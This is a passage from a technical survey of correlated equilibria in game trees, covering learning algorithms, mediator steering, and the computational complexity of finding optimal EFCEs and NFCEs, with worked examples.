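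The example tree has 15 nodes, counting leaves. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound requires about 13 million rounds to guarantee a gap of 0.01 with 99 per cent probability. A gap one tenth as large requires a hundred times as many rounds. The run in Chicken suggests that actual play can reach a given gap in far fewer rounds than the bound requires.

### Faster rates when everyone learns the same way

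The 1/√T rate comes from regret bounds that hold even against opponents who try to make learning difficult. Players who all use the same smooth method face an easier problem. If everyone changes strategy slowly, each player's payoffs also change slowly, so the last round's payoffs are a good prediction of the next round's. Anagnostides and colleagues use regret minimisers that act on such predictions and obtain a gap of order T^(−3/4).

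The difficulty is that a small change in the map can cause a large change in the strategy that the map leaves unchanged. For example, a Markov chain that moves between two states with probability 0.001 in each direction spends half its time in each. If the probability of moving from the second state to the first rises by only 0.002, to 0.003, it triples, and the chain spends 3/4 of its time in the first state.

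Anagnostides and colleagues therefore control relative changes. If no probability in this chain changes by more than 1 per cent of its value, the shares also change by only a few per cent. Extending this to a tree is harder, because small instabilities can build up from one infoset to the next. Existing techniques gave a bound that grew exponentially with the size of the game. They show that the instability grows with the sum of the numbers of actions along a path, not their product, so the bound stays polynomial.

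Researchers had already reached a convergence rate of 1/T, up to logarithmic factors, in games with a single move. Anagnostides, Farina and Sandholm (2023) extended this to extensive-form games in *Near-Optimal Φ-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, with trigger regret that grows only logarithmically in T.

| Year | Order of the EFCE gap | Fast regret bound holds | Rounds needed for a tenth of the gap |
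|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1/√T | against any opponents | 100 times as many |
| 2022 | 1/T^(3/4) | if all players use the method | about 22 times as many |
| 2023 | (log T)/T | if all players use the method | a little over 10 times as many |

These rates leave out factors that depend on the game, so a faster rate does not guarantee a smaller gap after a given number of rounds. The two faster rates also require a record of the players' mixed strategies, or many draws from them, because drawing a single plan per round generally adds an error of order 1/√T.

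Anagnostides and colleagues tested their method on Sheriff and on three-player versions of Kuhn poker, Liar's dice and Goofspiel, a card game with simultaneous bids. They compared it with two variants of the 2021 algorithm, one using regret matching and the other using multiplicative updates to probabilities. They describe the results as supporting the theory. For the methods that need a step size, they tried five scales from 0.01 to 100 and kept the best, so the results for those methods reflect performance after tuning.

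### A cheaper method for the coarse version

Players in an EFCCE decide whether to follow the advice before reading it, so a coarse trigger map replaces the strategy from an infoset onward, regardless of the move it contained there. This makes it much easier to find the strategy that the map leaves unchanged.

Anagnostides and colleagues give a formula for it. Suppose the averaged map gives weight λ(J) to declining the advice at infoset J and playing the continuation strategy τ_J. Then for every action a at an infoset I,

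q(I, a) = Σ λ(J) × τ_J(I, a) × q(σ_J) / Σ λ(J).

Both sums run over I and the player's infosets on the way to I, and σ_J is her last sequence before J. If all these weights are zero, she can divide the probability equally among the actions.

For example, give weight 3/4 to declining at A and then playing 1-3-5 or 2-7 with equal probability, and weight 1/4 to declining at D and playing 8. At A, the formula gives q(1) = q(2) = 1/2. At D, it gives

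q(7) = 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 and q(8) = 1/4 × q(2) = 1/8,

which add up to q(2), as they should.

Every entry depends only on entries higher up in the tree, so the computation doesn't need a Markov chain. In the map for an EFCE, by contrast, the probability moved to one action at I can depend on the probabilities of the other actions at I, so the player has to find them all together. The formula takes time proportional to the number of sequences times the depth of the player's part of the tree. The gap shrinks at the same rate, T^(−3/4).

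### Learning from sampled play, and against more deviations

With full feedback, a player learns how the others would have acted even at infosets that play did not reach. In a real card game she sees only her own cards, the moves along one path and her payoff. Song and colleagues gave the first algorithm with a guarantee for this setting. To reach a gap of ε, it needs a number of games of order

infosets × actions² / ε²,

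apart from logarithmic factors and the length of the game. "Infosets" and "actions" stand for the largest numbers that any player has. With full feedback, their method needs fewer rounds by a factor of the number of actions. The dependence on ε is the same in both cases, so seeing only sampled play costs a factor that depends on the game but does not change the 1/√T rate. Their gap is also the stricter one that limits the whole-strategy gain.

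The method of finding a strategy that a map leaves unchanged also works for larger sets of maps. Farina and Pipis applied it to all linear maps, which leads to a linear correlated equilibrium. Their algorithm's regret also grows as √T, and each round takes polynomial time, though the computations are heavy. Zhang and colleagues later described these maps as questions to the mediator and used that description to speed up each round, by several orders of magnitude in experiments. Extending the set to all swaps of whole plans would lead to an NFCE, but there are lower bounds on the number of rounds this takes.

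### Steering players towards a good equilibrium

Low trigger regret leads to some EFCE, but not necessarily a good one. In the signalling game, the players may settle on an EFCE in which the professor refuses everyone. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Asrın Efe Yorulmaz and Tamer Başar study a mediator who wants to lead learning players to the EFCE that is best for his objective. He knows the tree and the chance probabilities but not the players' payoffs, and after each round he sees only the path of play. He can make recommendations and pay the players, but cannot fine them.

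The mediator first has to find out what the players want. To learn how much worse an action is than the best one at the same infoset, he offers the player a payment for taking that action. If she takes it in at least 3/4 of the relevant rounds, the payment roughly covers the difference or exceeds it. If she takes it in at most 1/4 of them, the payment is too small or barely enough. He repeats this with different payments to narrow down the difference.

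A payment very close to the true difference may be inconclusive, so he tests two at a time. Suppose the difference is 0.3 and he knows only that it lies between 0 and 1. He offers 0.25 and 0.75 in separate series of rounds. The offer of 0.25 may be inconclusive, but 0.75 makes the action clearly the best, which lowers the upper limit from 1 to about 0.78. Meanwhile, he pays the other players to stick to a fixed profile so the difference stays the same.

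These tests take up about T^(3/4) of the T rounds. Throughout the process, the mediator uses his latest estimates to improve a distribution μ over profiles. He scores it by

(value of his objective) / λ − (largest gain from disobeying),

and lets λ grow with T, so that disobedience matters more and more relative to the objective. In the remaining rounds he draws recommendations from the average of the distributions so far, and pays each player according to what happened:

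| What happened | Payment to the player | Amount for two players and T = 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone obeyed | T^(−1/8) | 0.1 |
| She obeyed but someone else did not | 8n × T^(1/8) | 160 |
| She disobeyed | 0 | 0 |

Early on, a player may hesitate to follow her advice because the others have not yet learned to follow theirs. The large payment insures her against this risk, so obeying is still worthwhile. Once everyone obeys, the mediator has to pay only the small bonus.

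With high probability, the following quantities shrink at these rates, up to logarithmic factors:

- The shortfall of the mediator's objective from its value in the best EFCE shrinks as T^(−1/4).
- The directness gap, which measures how far the average distribution of outcomes is from the one that he asked for, also shrinks as T^(−1/4).
- The average payment per round shrinks as T^(−1/8).

Earlier steering methods needed to know the target equilibrium in advance or required full feedback. The rates here are slow, however. Cutting the first two quantities to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds, and cutting the average payment to a tenth takes 100 million times as many. The total paid can keep growing, as fast as T^(7/8). The directness gap can also understate errors, because it averages over rounds before comparing, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

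The result assumes that the players have no regret within each context. A context is a label that the mediator shows a player before a round, and she learns separately for each label. Every test uses new labels, while all steering rounds share one. This assumption is stronger than low regret overall, because the tests make up a vanishing share of the rounds, so a player could ignore the incentives in every test and still have low average regret. Her answers would then mislead the mediator. The mediator also needs to know how fast her regret shrinks to decide how long each test should last. Yorulmaz and Başar suggest relaxing the assumption of no regret within each context in further work.

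Their main experiment uses two-player Kuhn poker, with ten runs of 50,000 steering rounds. The players learn by CFR+, a variant of CFR. After an initial phase, all three quantities fall, as the theory predicts. The curves cover only the steering rounds and leave out the tests. Kuhn poker is zero-sum, so each player's expected payoff is the same in every EFCE, and steering can change only which outcomes produce it.

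The game is small enough for the mediator to list all profiles. With three cards, each player has six infosets with two actions each, and therefore 64 full strategies, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 profiles. The mediator has to learn payoff differences for every profile and every infoset reachable under it, which takes up to 98,304 tests. Large games have too many profiles for this form of the method.

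## How hard it is to compute an exact or an optimal equilibrium

Finding some EFCE is much easier than finding one with a high total payoff. In the signalling game, for example, a procedure that looks for any EFCE may stop at the one in which the professor refuses everyone. Cheval and colleagues therefore separate the problem of finding any equilibrium from that of deciding whether some equilibrium has a sum of payoffs above a given threshold. For the EFCE, the second problem is NP-hard in general, but an algorithm can solve the first in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most a fixed power of the size of the game.

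### Finding any EFCE

Wan Huang and Bernhard von Stengel gave the first polynomial-time method for computing an EFCE in 2008, by adapting Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden's "ellipsoid against hope" algorithm. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues explain in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) that the original algorithm requires each player to have at most a polynomial number of pure strategies, which rules out most game trees. Huang and von Stengel could use it for the EFCE because an EFCE only has to withstand trigger deviations.

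The method starts from a fact about linear inequalities. If a game had no EFCE, there would be a list of weights, one for each trigger deviation and none of them negative, such that the weighted sum of the players' gains is at least 1 at every strategy profile. Every game has an EFCE, so no such weights exist. The algorithm looks for them anyway:

1. It encloses all candidate weights in an ellipsoid and tests the weights at the centre.
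2. For each player, it averages the trigger maps with these weights and finds a strategy that the averaged map leaves unchanged, as in the learning algorithm. If the players draw their plans independently from these strategies, the weighted sum of gains is zero on average. It is therefore at most zero for some profile, so the weights fail.
3. The failed condition rules out one side of the ellipsoid. The algorithm encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats.
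4. After polynomially many rounds, the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution. The conditions collected so far are then enough to rule out all weights, so some mixture of the strategies collected along the way is an EFCE. A small linear program finds it.

The number of continuations can be exponential, but the algorithm doesn't need a separate weight for each. It describes the weights on a trigger's continuations with a sequence-form vector, which has one entry per sequence.

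Rounding errors could leave the original algorithm with only an approximate equilibrium. Albert Jiang and Kevin Leyton-Brown removed this problem in a 2015 article. Their version collects a single pure profile in each round instead of independent mixed strategies. It fixes one choice at a time, always picking an option that keeps the average weighted gain at or below zero.

Chicken is small enough to follow this by hand. Give weight 1 to each driver's two deviations, "drive on instead of swerving" and "swerve instead of driving on". Both averaged maps then leave a 50–50 strategy unchanged. The weighted sums of the two drivers' gains are:

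| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 2 | −3 |
| **Player 1 drives on** | −3 | 4 |

The average of the four cells is zero. If Player 1 swerves, the average falls to −0.5, so the algorithm fixes that choice. It then chooses driving on for Player 2, which gives a sum of −3. Neither driver can gain by deviating from this profile, so no weights can make its sum positive, and the search ends after one round. The result is an exact EFCE with payoffs of 2 and 7, a total of 9, while the best EFCE gives the drivers a total of 10.5.

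The ellipsoid method is slow in practice, but it needs less computation than the learning algorithms to reach high accuracy, because its running time grows only polynomially with the number of digits of accuracy.

### A linear program for the best EFCE

Adding an objective makes step 2 much harder, because the algorithm must find the profile that maximizes the objective minus the weighted gains, rather than any profile whose weighted gain is at most zero. There may be exponentially many profiles to search.

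For two players and no chance moves, *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* gives a linear program that does not list the profiles. Its main variables are the joint probabilities ξ(s, t) that the mediator draws a plan for Player 1 containing the sequence s and a plan for Player 2 containing the sequence t. The program needs ξ(s, t) only for relevant pairs, in which either one sequence is empty or the two sequences end at infosets that can occur in the same play of the game.

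The variables have to satisfy consistency equations. These are the flow equations of the sequence form, applied to one player while the other's sequence stays fixed:

ξ(∅, ∅) = 1 and ξ(s, t) ≥ 0

ξ(s, t) = the sum of ξ((I, a), t) over all actions a at I, for every infoset I of Player 1 that follows s

ξ(s, t) = the sum of ξ(s, (J, b)) over all actions b at J, for every infoset J of Player 2 that follows t

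The last two equations hold wherever the pairs on their right-hand sides are relevant. In the example tree, one of them requires the probability of "1 for Player 1 and left at R for Player 2" to equal the sum of the probabilities of "3 and left at R" and "4 and left at R".

The incentive constraints come from the backward pass that finds a player's best continuation. For each trigger (I, a) of Player 1, the program has a variable V(J) for I and every later infoset J of hers. It stands for the most she can collect from J onward after disobeying at that trigger. For every action b at J,

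V(J) ≥ Σ u₁(z) × ξ((I, a), t_z) + Σ V(K).

The sums cover the same leaves z and infosets K as in the backward pass, and t_z is Player 2's last sequence on the path to z. One more inequality says that disobeying must not pay:

V(I) ≤ Σ u₁(z) × ξ(s_z, t_z), over the leaves z that come after action a at I,

where s_z is her own last sequence on the path to z. Player 2 has the same constraints with the roles exchanged. All of them are linear, so the program can maximise the sum of payoffs or any other linear objective.

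Take the version of the example tree in which Player 1 gets 5 after action 3, 2 after action 4, 1 after action 5, 3 after action 6, 0 after action 7 and 4 after action 8. Suppose the mediator always gives her the plan 2-8, and let x be the probability that Player 2's plan says left at R. For the trigger (A, 2), the constraints are:

| Infoset | Constraints |
|---|---|
| B | V(B) ≥ 5x and V(B) ≥ 2x |
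| C | V(C) ≥ 1 − x and V(C) ≥ 3(1 − x) |
| D | V(D) ≥ 0 and V(D) ≥ 4 |
| A | V(A) ≥ V(B) + V(C) and V(A) ≥ V(D) |
| Obedience | V(A) ≤ 4 |

Together they require 5x + 3(1 − x) ≤ 4, so x can be at most 1/2. With x = 0.6, the distribution had an EFCE gap of 0.2. Player 2 gets 0 at every outcome and so follows any advice, which means the mediator only has to lower x to 1/2 to get an exact EFCE.

This tree has 33 relevant pairs, more than its 24 profiles, but larger games can have far fewer pairs than profiles. For example, if Player 2 openly picks one of 20 moves and Player 1 answers each with one of two moves, there are 861 pairs and about 21 million profiles. In general, the program's size grows at most with the square of the size of the tree. Battleship and Sheriff have two players and no chance moves, so the program applies to both.

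To use a solution, the mediator must turn the numbers ξ(s, t) into actual plans. He works down the tree and draws each new move according to its probability, given the other player's earlier recommendations. Without chance moves, this works because only one of Player 2's sequences matters when the mediator draws a move for Player 1. Two paths to an infoset of Player 1 contain the same moves by her, so they can first separate only where Player 2 chooses, and his plan contains at most one of the two choices. If a chance move separates the paths, his plan may contain recommendations on both.

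### Chance moves and probabilities that do not fit together

Suppose chance deals each player a red or a blue card, independently and with equal probability. Each player sees only their own card and picks heads or tails. If both cards are blue, both players get 1 for picking different sides. In all other cases, both get 1 for picking the same side. Otherwise they get 0. The following joint probabilities would make them win every time:

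| | P2 red: heads | P2 red: tails | P2 blue: heads | P2 blue: tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P1 red: heads** | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **P1 red: tails** | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **P1 blue: heads** | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **P1 blue: tails** | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The table satisfies every consistency equation. Each combination of cards has a block of four cells that add up to 1, and each move has probability 1/2 in every block where it appears. But no distribution over plans produces these numbers. Suppose Player 1's plan has heads for red. By the top row, Player 2's plan must then have heads for both colours. If Player 2's plan has heads for red, Player 1's must have heads for blue, and then Player 2's must have tails for blue, which is a contradiction.

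Any pair of plans loses for at least one of the four combinations of cards, so the players win at most 3/4 of the time. The linear program gives a total payoff of 2, but the best EFCE has a total payoff of only 1.5. So with chance moves, the program gives only an upper bound on the best total payoff.

The bound can still be exact, as it is in the signalling game. The student's two infosets and the professor's two are connected in the same way as those in the card game, but the argument that limited the payoffs to a triangle used only joint probabilities of pairs of moves, so the program finds the right payoffs.

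A mediator who learned both cards could produce the table, because he would have to choose only one pair of moves instead of advice for all four situations at once. The players would report their cards honestly because they have the same payoff. Cheval and colleagues note that researchers have found polynomial-time methods for optimal equilibria in all game trees for some other kinds of mediator. An EFCE mediator has to prepare the advice for every card in advance, which makes the optimum hard to find.

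### Satisfiability written as a game

A reduction from satisfiability shows that the difficulty isn't specific to one linear program. Satisfiability asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes every clause true. It is the standard NP-complete problem. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest ones in it. The formula becomes a two-player game:

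1. Chance picks one of the clauses with equal probability.
2. Player 1 sees the clause and picks one of its literals, such as "x" or "not x".
3. Player 2 sees only the variable in that literal and answers "true" or "false".
4. Both players get 1 if the answer makes the literal true, and 0 if not.

Player 2 has one infoset for each variable and doesn't know which clause chance picked, so his plan gives each variable a single truth value. If this assignment satisfies every clause, Player 1 can always pick a true literal and both players get 1. If no assignment satisfies every clause, every pair of plans fails on at least one clause, so every mixture of them sometimes fails too.

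The players share the same payoff, so neither can gain by deviating from the best pair of plans. That pair is a Nash equilibrium and therefore also an NFCE and an EFCE. The highest payoff in an EFCE equals the largest fraction of clauses that one assignment can satisfy. An algorithm that could always find the best EFCE in polynomial time would also solve satisfiability in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

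For the formula with the four clauses "x or y", "not x or y", "x or not y" and "not x or not y", the linear program would give a payoff of 1, but the best payoff is 3/4 because any assignment satisfies exactly three clauses. To get 1, let each variable be true with probability 1/2, and at each clause let Player 1 pick either literal with probability 1/2, always one that is true. For "x or y", this means picking x exactly when x is true and y exactly when y is true, so x and y must have opposite values. For "not x or y", they must have the same value. The program's constraints don't rule out this contradiction, because Player 2's infosets for x and y never occur in the same play and no variable in the program describes them jointly.

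Finding a nearly optimal EFCE is also NP-hard. Johan Håstad proved that, for any constant ε between 0 and 1/8, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses, even if every clause has three literals. In the game, this makes it NP-hard to find an EFCE with more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of the best total payoff.

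Cheval and colleagues proved that the threshold problem for the EFCE is also in NP, and therefore NP-complete, for any number of players and with chance moves. Their proof uses a compact description of optimal EFCEs. The formula for the trigger gain shows why one exists. It depends on the distribution only through the numbers μ(I, a, z) and μ(z), so there is at most one number for each combination of a trigger and a leaf, plus one for each leaf. By a theorem of Constantin Carathéodory, if m numbers describe a mixture of profiles, a mixture of at most m + 1 of the same profiles produces the same numbers. With 1,000 triggers and 10,000 leaves, about ten million profiles are enough. A list of these profiles with their probabilities is then a proof of polynomial length, and a backward pass for each trigger checks it.

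The same classification holds for the coarse and agent-form versions. For the agent-form versions, the threshold problem is NP-complete even in two-player games without chance moves, whereas the linear program solves it for the EFCE in these games.

### Games where the optimum is within reach

Chance moves cause no difficulty if both players see their outcome. The contradiction in the table arises because, in the card game, Player 1's infoset for a red card can occur together with either of Player 2's infosets. If both cards were dealt face up, each combination of cards would have its own pair of infosets. The mediator could then draw the advice for each combination separately.

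Gabriele Farina and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2020 that one can compute an optimal EFCE in polynomial time in two-player games with public chance moves. Their result covers a larger class they call triangle-free games, which excludes games with certain patterns of infosets that can occur together, including the pattern in the card game.

For games with a small amount of private information, Zhang and colleagues, who computed the optimal equilibria of the ride-sharing game, represent the mediator's possible plans as a graph. The size of this graph grows exponentially only in a parameter that measures how the players' information is structured. Their method is therefore a fixed-parameter algorithm: as long as the parameter stays small, the running time is polynomial in the size of the tree, even with chance moves that only one player sees.

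Another approach is column generation, which starts with a short list of plans and finds the best equilibrium that uses only those plans. It then searches for a plan that would improve the result, adds it to the list and repeats. The search is the NP-hard step, so no polynomial-time method can do it for every game unless P equals NP, but it may be quick in a particular game.

### Finding the best NFCE is harder still

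The proof that a short list of profiles is enough for an EFCE does not carry over to the NFCE. An NFCE has to withstand a different deviation after each complete plan the mediator might recommend. Its conditions therefore need one number for each plan and leaf, rather than one for each trigger and leaf, and there can be exponentially many plans.

Cheval and colleagues construct games of polynomial size in which every optimal NFCE needs exponentially many profiles. They use these games to prove that the threshold problem for the NFCE is PSPACE-hard if the number of players is part of the input. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains NP.

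Florian Horn, one of the coauthors, strengthened this result in a 2026 preprint. Cheval and colleagues report that the preprint proves the problem complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, for games with chance moves. Solving Aumann's linear program for the whole payoff table takes exponential time, and Horn's result means that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. Unlike a limit based on NP-hardness, this limit doesn't depend on an unproved assumption, because some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

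The best correlated equilibrium is easier to find than the best Nash equilibrium in games given as payoff tables, but harder to find in games given as trees. The comparison uses one more complexity class, ∃ℝ, which contains the problems that amount to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. ∃ℝ lies between NP and PSPACE.

| Threshold problem for | In a payoff table | In a tree with chance moves and any number of players |
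|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | NP-complete with two players, ∃ℝ-complete with three or more | ∃ℝ-complete |
| NFCE | Polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| EFCE | Polynomial time | NP-complete |

The NFCE and the EFCE are the same for a game given as a payoff table, but in a game tree the EFCE reveals the advice gradually, which makes an optimal EFCE easier to compute than an optimal NFCE.

Much less is known about the NFCE without chance moves. Von Stengel and Forges proved that the threshold problem is NP-hard even for two players. Cheval and colleagues first claimed that their PSPACE-hardness result extends to games without chance moves, but withdrew the claim after finding that their construction did not support it.

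### Finding any NFCE

The method of Huang and von Stengel doesn't work for the NFCE, because the search would need weights for exponentially many recommended plans. In November 2026, Cheval and colleagues showed that finding an NFCE is in PPAD. PPAD is the class of search problems in which a solution must exist because a path that starts in a finite directed graph must also end. The graph may be exponentially large and given only by a rule for finding each node's neighbours. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player payoff table is PPAD-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

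Their algorithm uses the fact that independent draws from a Nash equilibrium form an NFCE:

1. Find an approximate Nash equilibrium of the tree with an extremely small error. Kousha Etessami had shown that this problem is in PPAD.
2. Rewrite each player's behaviour strategy as a mixture of a few plans. If dᵢ is the sum of (number of actions − 1) over player i's infosets, then dᵢ + 1 plans are enough.
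3. Choose a small set of profiles from all the combinations of these plans, without changing any player's gain from any deviation. The algorithm adds one player at a time and discards superfluous combinations before adding the next.
4. Solve a linear program for exact probabilities on the remaining profiles. The error in step 1 is below the threshold that guarantees a solution.

Step 3 is necessary when there are many players. If ten players each have ten two-action information sets, each player would have up to 11 plans, and these can be combined in about 26 billion ways. The algorithm never keeps more than 1,101 of these combinations.

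The result also shows that every game with rational payoffs and chance probabilities has an exact NFCE that one can write with a polynomial number of digits. This is not true of Nash equilibria, because in some three-player games every Nash equilibrium has irrational probabilities.

It is still unknown whether finding an NFCE is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Cheval and colleagues prove PPAD-hardness only for the problem of finding an NFCE that uses at most a given number of profiles. For two players, one such limit is (d₁ + 1)(d₂ + 1), and an NFCE within this limit always exists.

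The proof combines two games. A public coin toss decides whether the players play an r × r payoff table or a matching game. In the matching game, each player chooses one of m labels. Player 1 wins if the labels match, and Player 2 wins if they differ. In equilibrium, neither player can predict the other's label, even from their own whole plan, so the labels must be independent and equally likely. This alone takes at least m² profiles. With r = 10, the proof uses m = 8,192, so the matching game needs about 67.1 million profiles. The limit is about 67.3 million, so the players' moves in the payoff table must be nearly independent. Those moves therefore form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the table, with an error of at most about 0.033. Finding one with an error of at most 1/r, or 0.1 here, is already PPAD-hard.

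This argument might not apply to an algorithm that could use more profiles. The limit on profiles also makes hardness easier to prove. According to Anagnostides and colleagues, known techniques for proving PPAD-hardness do not work for problems whose solutions form a convex set, as the set of all NFCEs of a game does. The equilibria within the limit need not form a convex set, since a mixture of two of them can use too many profiles.

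### Approximate NFCEs and the limits of learning

Players can learn an approximate NFCE by keeping their swap regret low. Swap regret is regret against all rules that replace whole plans with other plans.

Binghui Peng and Aviad Rubinstein, and separately Yuval Dagan and three colleagues, found algorithms that keep swap regret low even when there are exponentially many plans. Their papers appeared in 2023 and were published in 2024. The algorithms give a polynomial-time approximation scheme for extensive-form games, so for any fixed error ε, the running time is polynomial in the size of the game.

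The drawback is that the number of rounds, and so the running time, grows exponentially in 1/ε, because the average swap regret after T rounds shrinks only as 1/log T. If the number of rounds were exactly e^(1/ε), an error of 0.1 would take about 22,000 rounds, 0.05 about 485 million, and 0.01 about 10⁴³. For the EFCE, reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes at most about a hundred times as many rounds.

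Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2026 that no learning algorithm can avoid this kind of growth. To guarantee an average swap regret as small as some fixed power of 1/d, where d is the dimension of the strategy set, any algorithm needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with d. For a tree, d is at most the number of sequences. The bound applies to extensive-form games and holds however much computing power the player has, because the obstacle is a lack of information about future payoffs.

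The payoffs in this bound come from an adversary, so it doesn't rule out computing an approximate NFCE in another way when the whole game is known. It also doesn't apply to trigger regret. According to *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, it is still open whether an algorithm can approximate an NFCE in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε, even for two-player trees. The paper gives such an algorithm for Markov games with a fixed number of players and a finite number of stages, in which everyone always sees the current state. The algorithm solves the last stage first and works backwards, state by state. In a tree with hidden information, an infoset can contain nodes from different parts of the game, so one cannot solve those parts separately.

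### Hardness in polytope games

The strongest hardness results for finding any correlated equilibrium are for polytope games, which are more general than game trees. Each player's strategy set in a polytope game can be any shape described by linear inequalities, and the sequence-form strategies of a game tree are a special case.

Anagnostides and colleagues start from an imitation game. Player 1 names a point x and loses the squared distance between it and Player 2's point y. Player 2 loses the squared distance between y and f(x), where f is a known function. Under squared loss, the best response to an uncertain target is its average. In a correlated equilibrium, each x that the mediator recommends is therefore an average of possible values of y, and each y is an average of possible values of f(x). The recommended points x form what they call a fixed set, in which every point is a weighted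 average of the values of f at points in the set.

If the fixed set contains only one point, f leaves that point unchanged, and finding such a fixed point is PPAD-hard in general. A larger fixed set may not contain a fixed point. For example, f(x) = 1 − x swaps 0 and 1, so {0, 1} is a fixed set, but the only fixed point of f is 1/2. The paper therefore slows the function down by moving each point x only a fraction α of the way towards f(x). With α = 0.01, the slowed function turns 0 into 0.01 and 1 into 0.99, so {0, 1} is no longer a fixed set, while 1/2 is still a fixed point. The paper runs several copies side by side with different values of α, which ensures that every sufficiently small fixed set yields an approximate fixed point.

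These results also limit the number of profiles, but the limit can be any chosen polynomial. The proof for trees covers only particular limits:

| Games | Error allowed | Limit on profiles | Finding a correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, payoffs quadratic in own strategy | Some power of 1/size | Any polynomial | PPAD-hard |
| Polytope games with multilinear payoffs | Exponentially small | Any polynomial | PPAD-hard |
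| Polytope games with multilinear payoffs | Some power of 1/size | Any polynomial | PPAD-hard, using PCP-for-PPAD |
| Two-player trees (NFCE) | None | Particular quadratic limits | PPAD-hard |
| Trees (NFCE) | None | None | Open |

The first three rows do not cover extensive-form games. The proof for polytope games requires strategy sets with auxiliary variables and inequalities that approximate the squares in the imitation game, and the flow equations of a game tree don't provide these. The problem can therefore be hard for general polytope games even if it is easy for every extensive-form game.

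The third row relies on a conjecture that Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein made in 2016 about circuits whose gates impose approximate conditions on numbers. In the polynomial-time form given in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), the conjecture is that it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy all but a small constant fraction of the gates, for some fixed error at each gate. The original conjecture also requires a reduction that hardly increases the size of the problem.

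OpenAI has published a proof of the original conjecture in a manuscript dated 25 September 2026. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) cites this manuscript, which is in the same online repository as the 722 mathematical manuscripts whose release Lance Fortnow reported on 7 October in *Open No More* (2026). With this proof, the third row holds without further assumptions. Anagnostides and colleagues still state their result conditionally until human experts have checked the proof, and the paper on Hylland-Zeckhauser models also keeps the conjecture as a hypothesis. Another October paper, *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026), narrows the range of constants for which the conjecture can hold. None of the results on trees depend on the conjecture.
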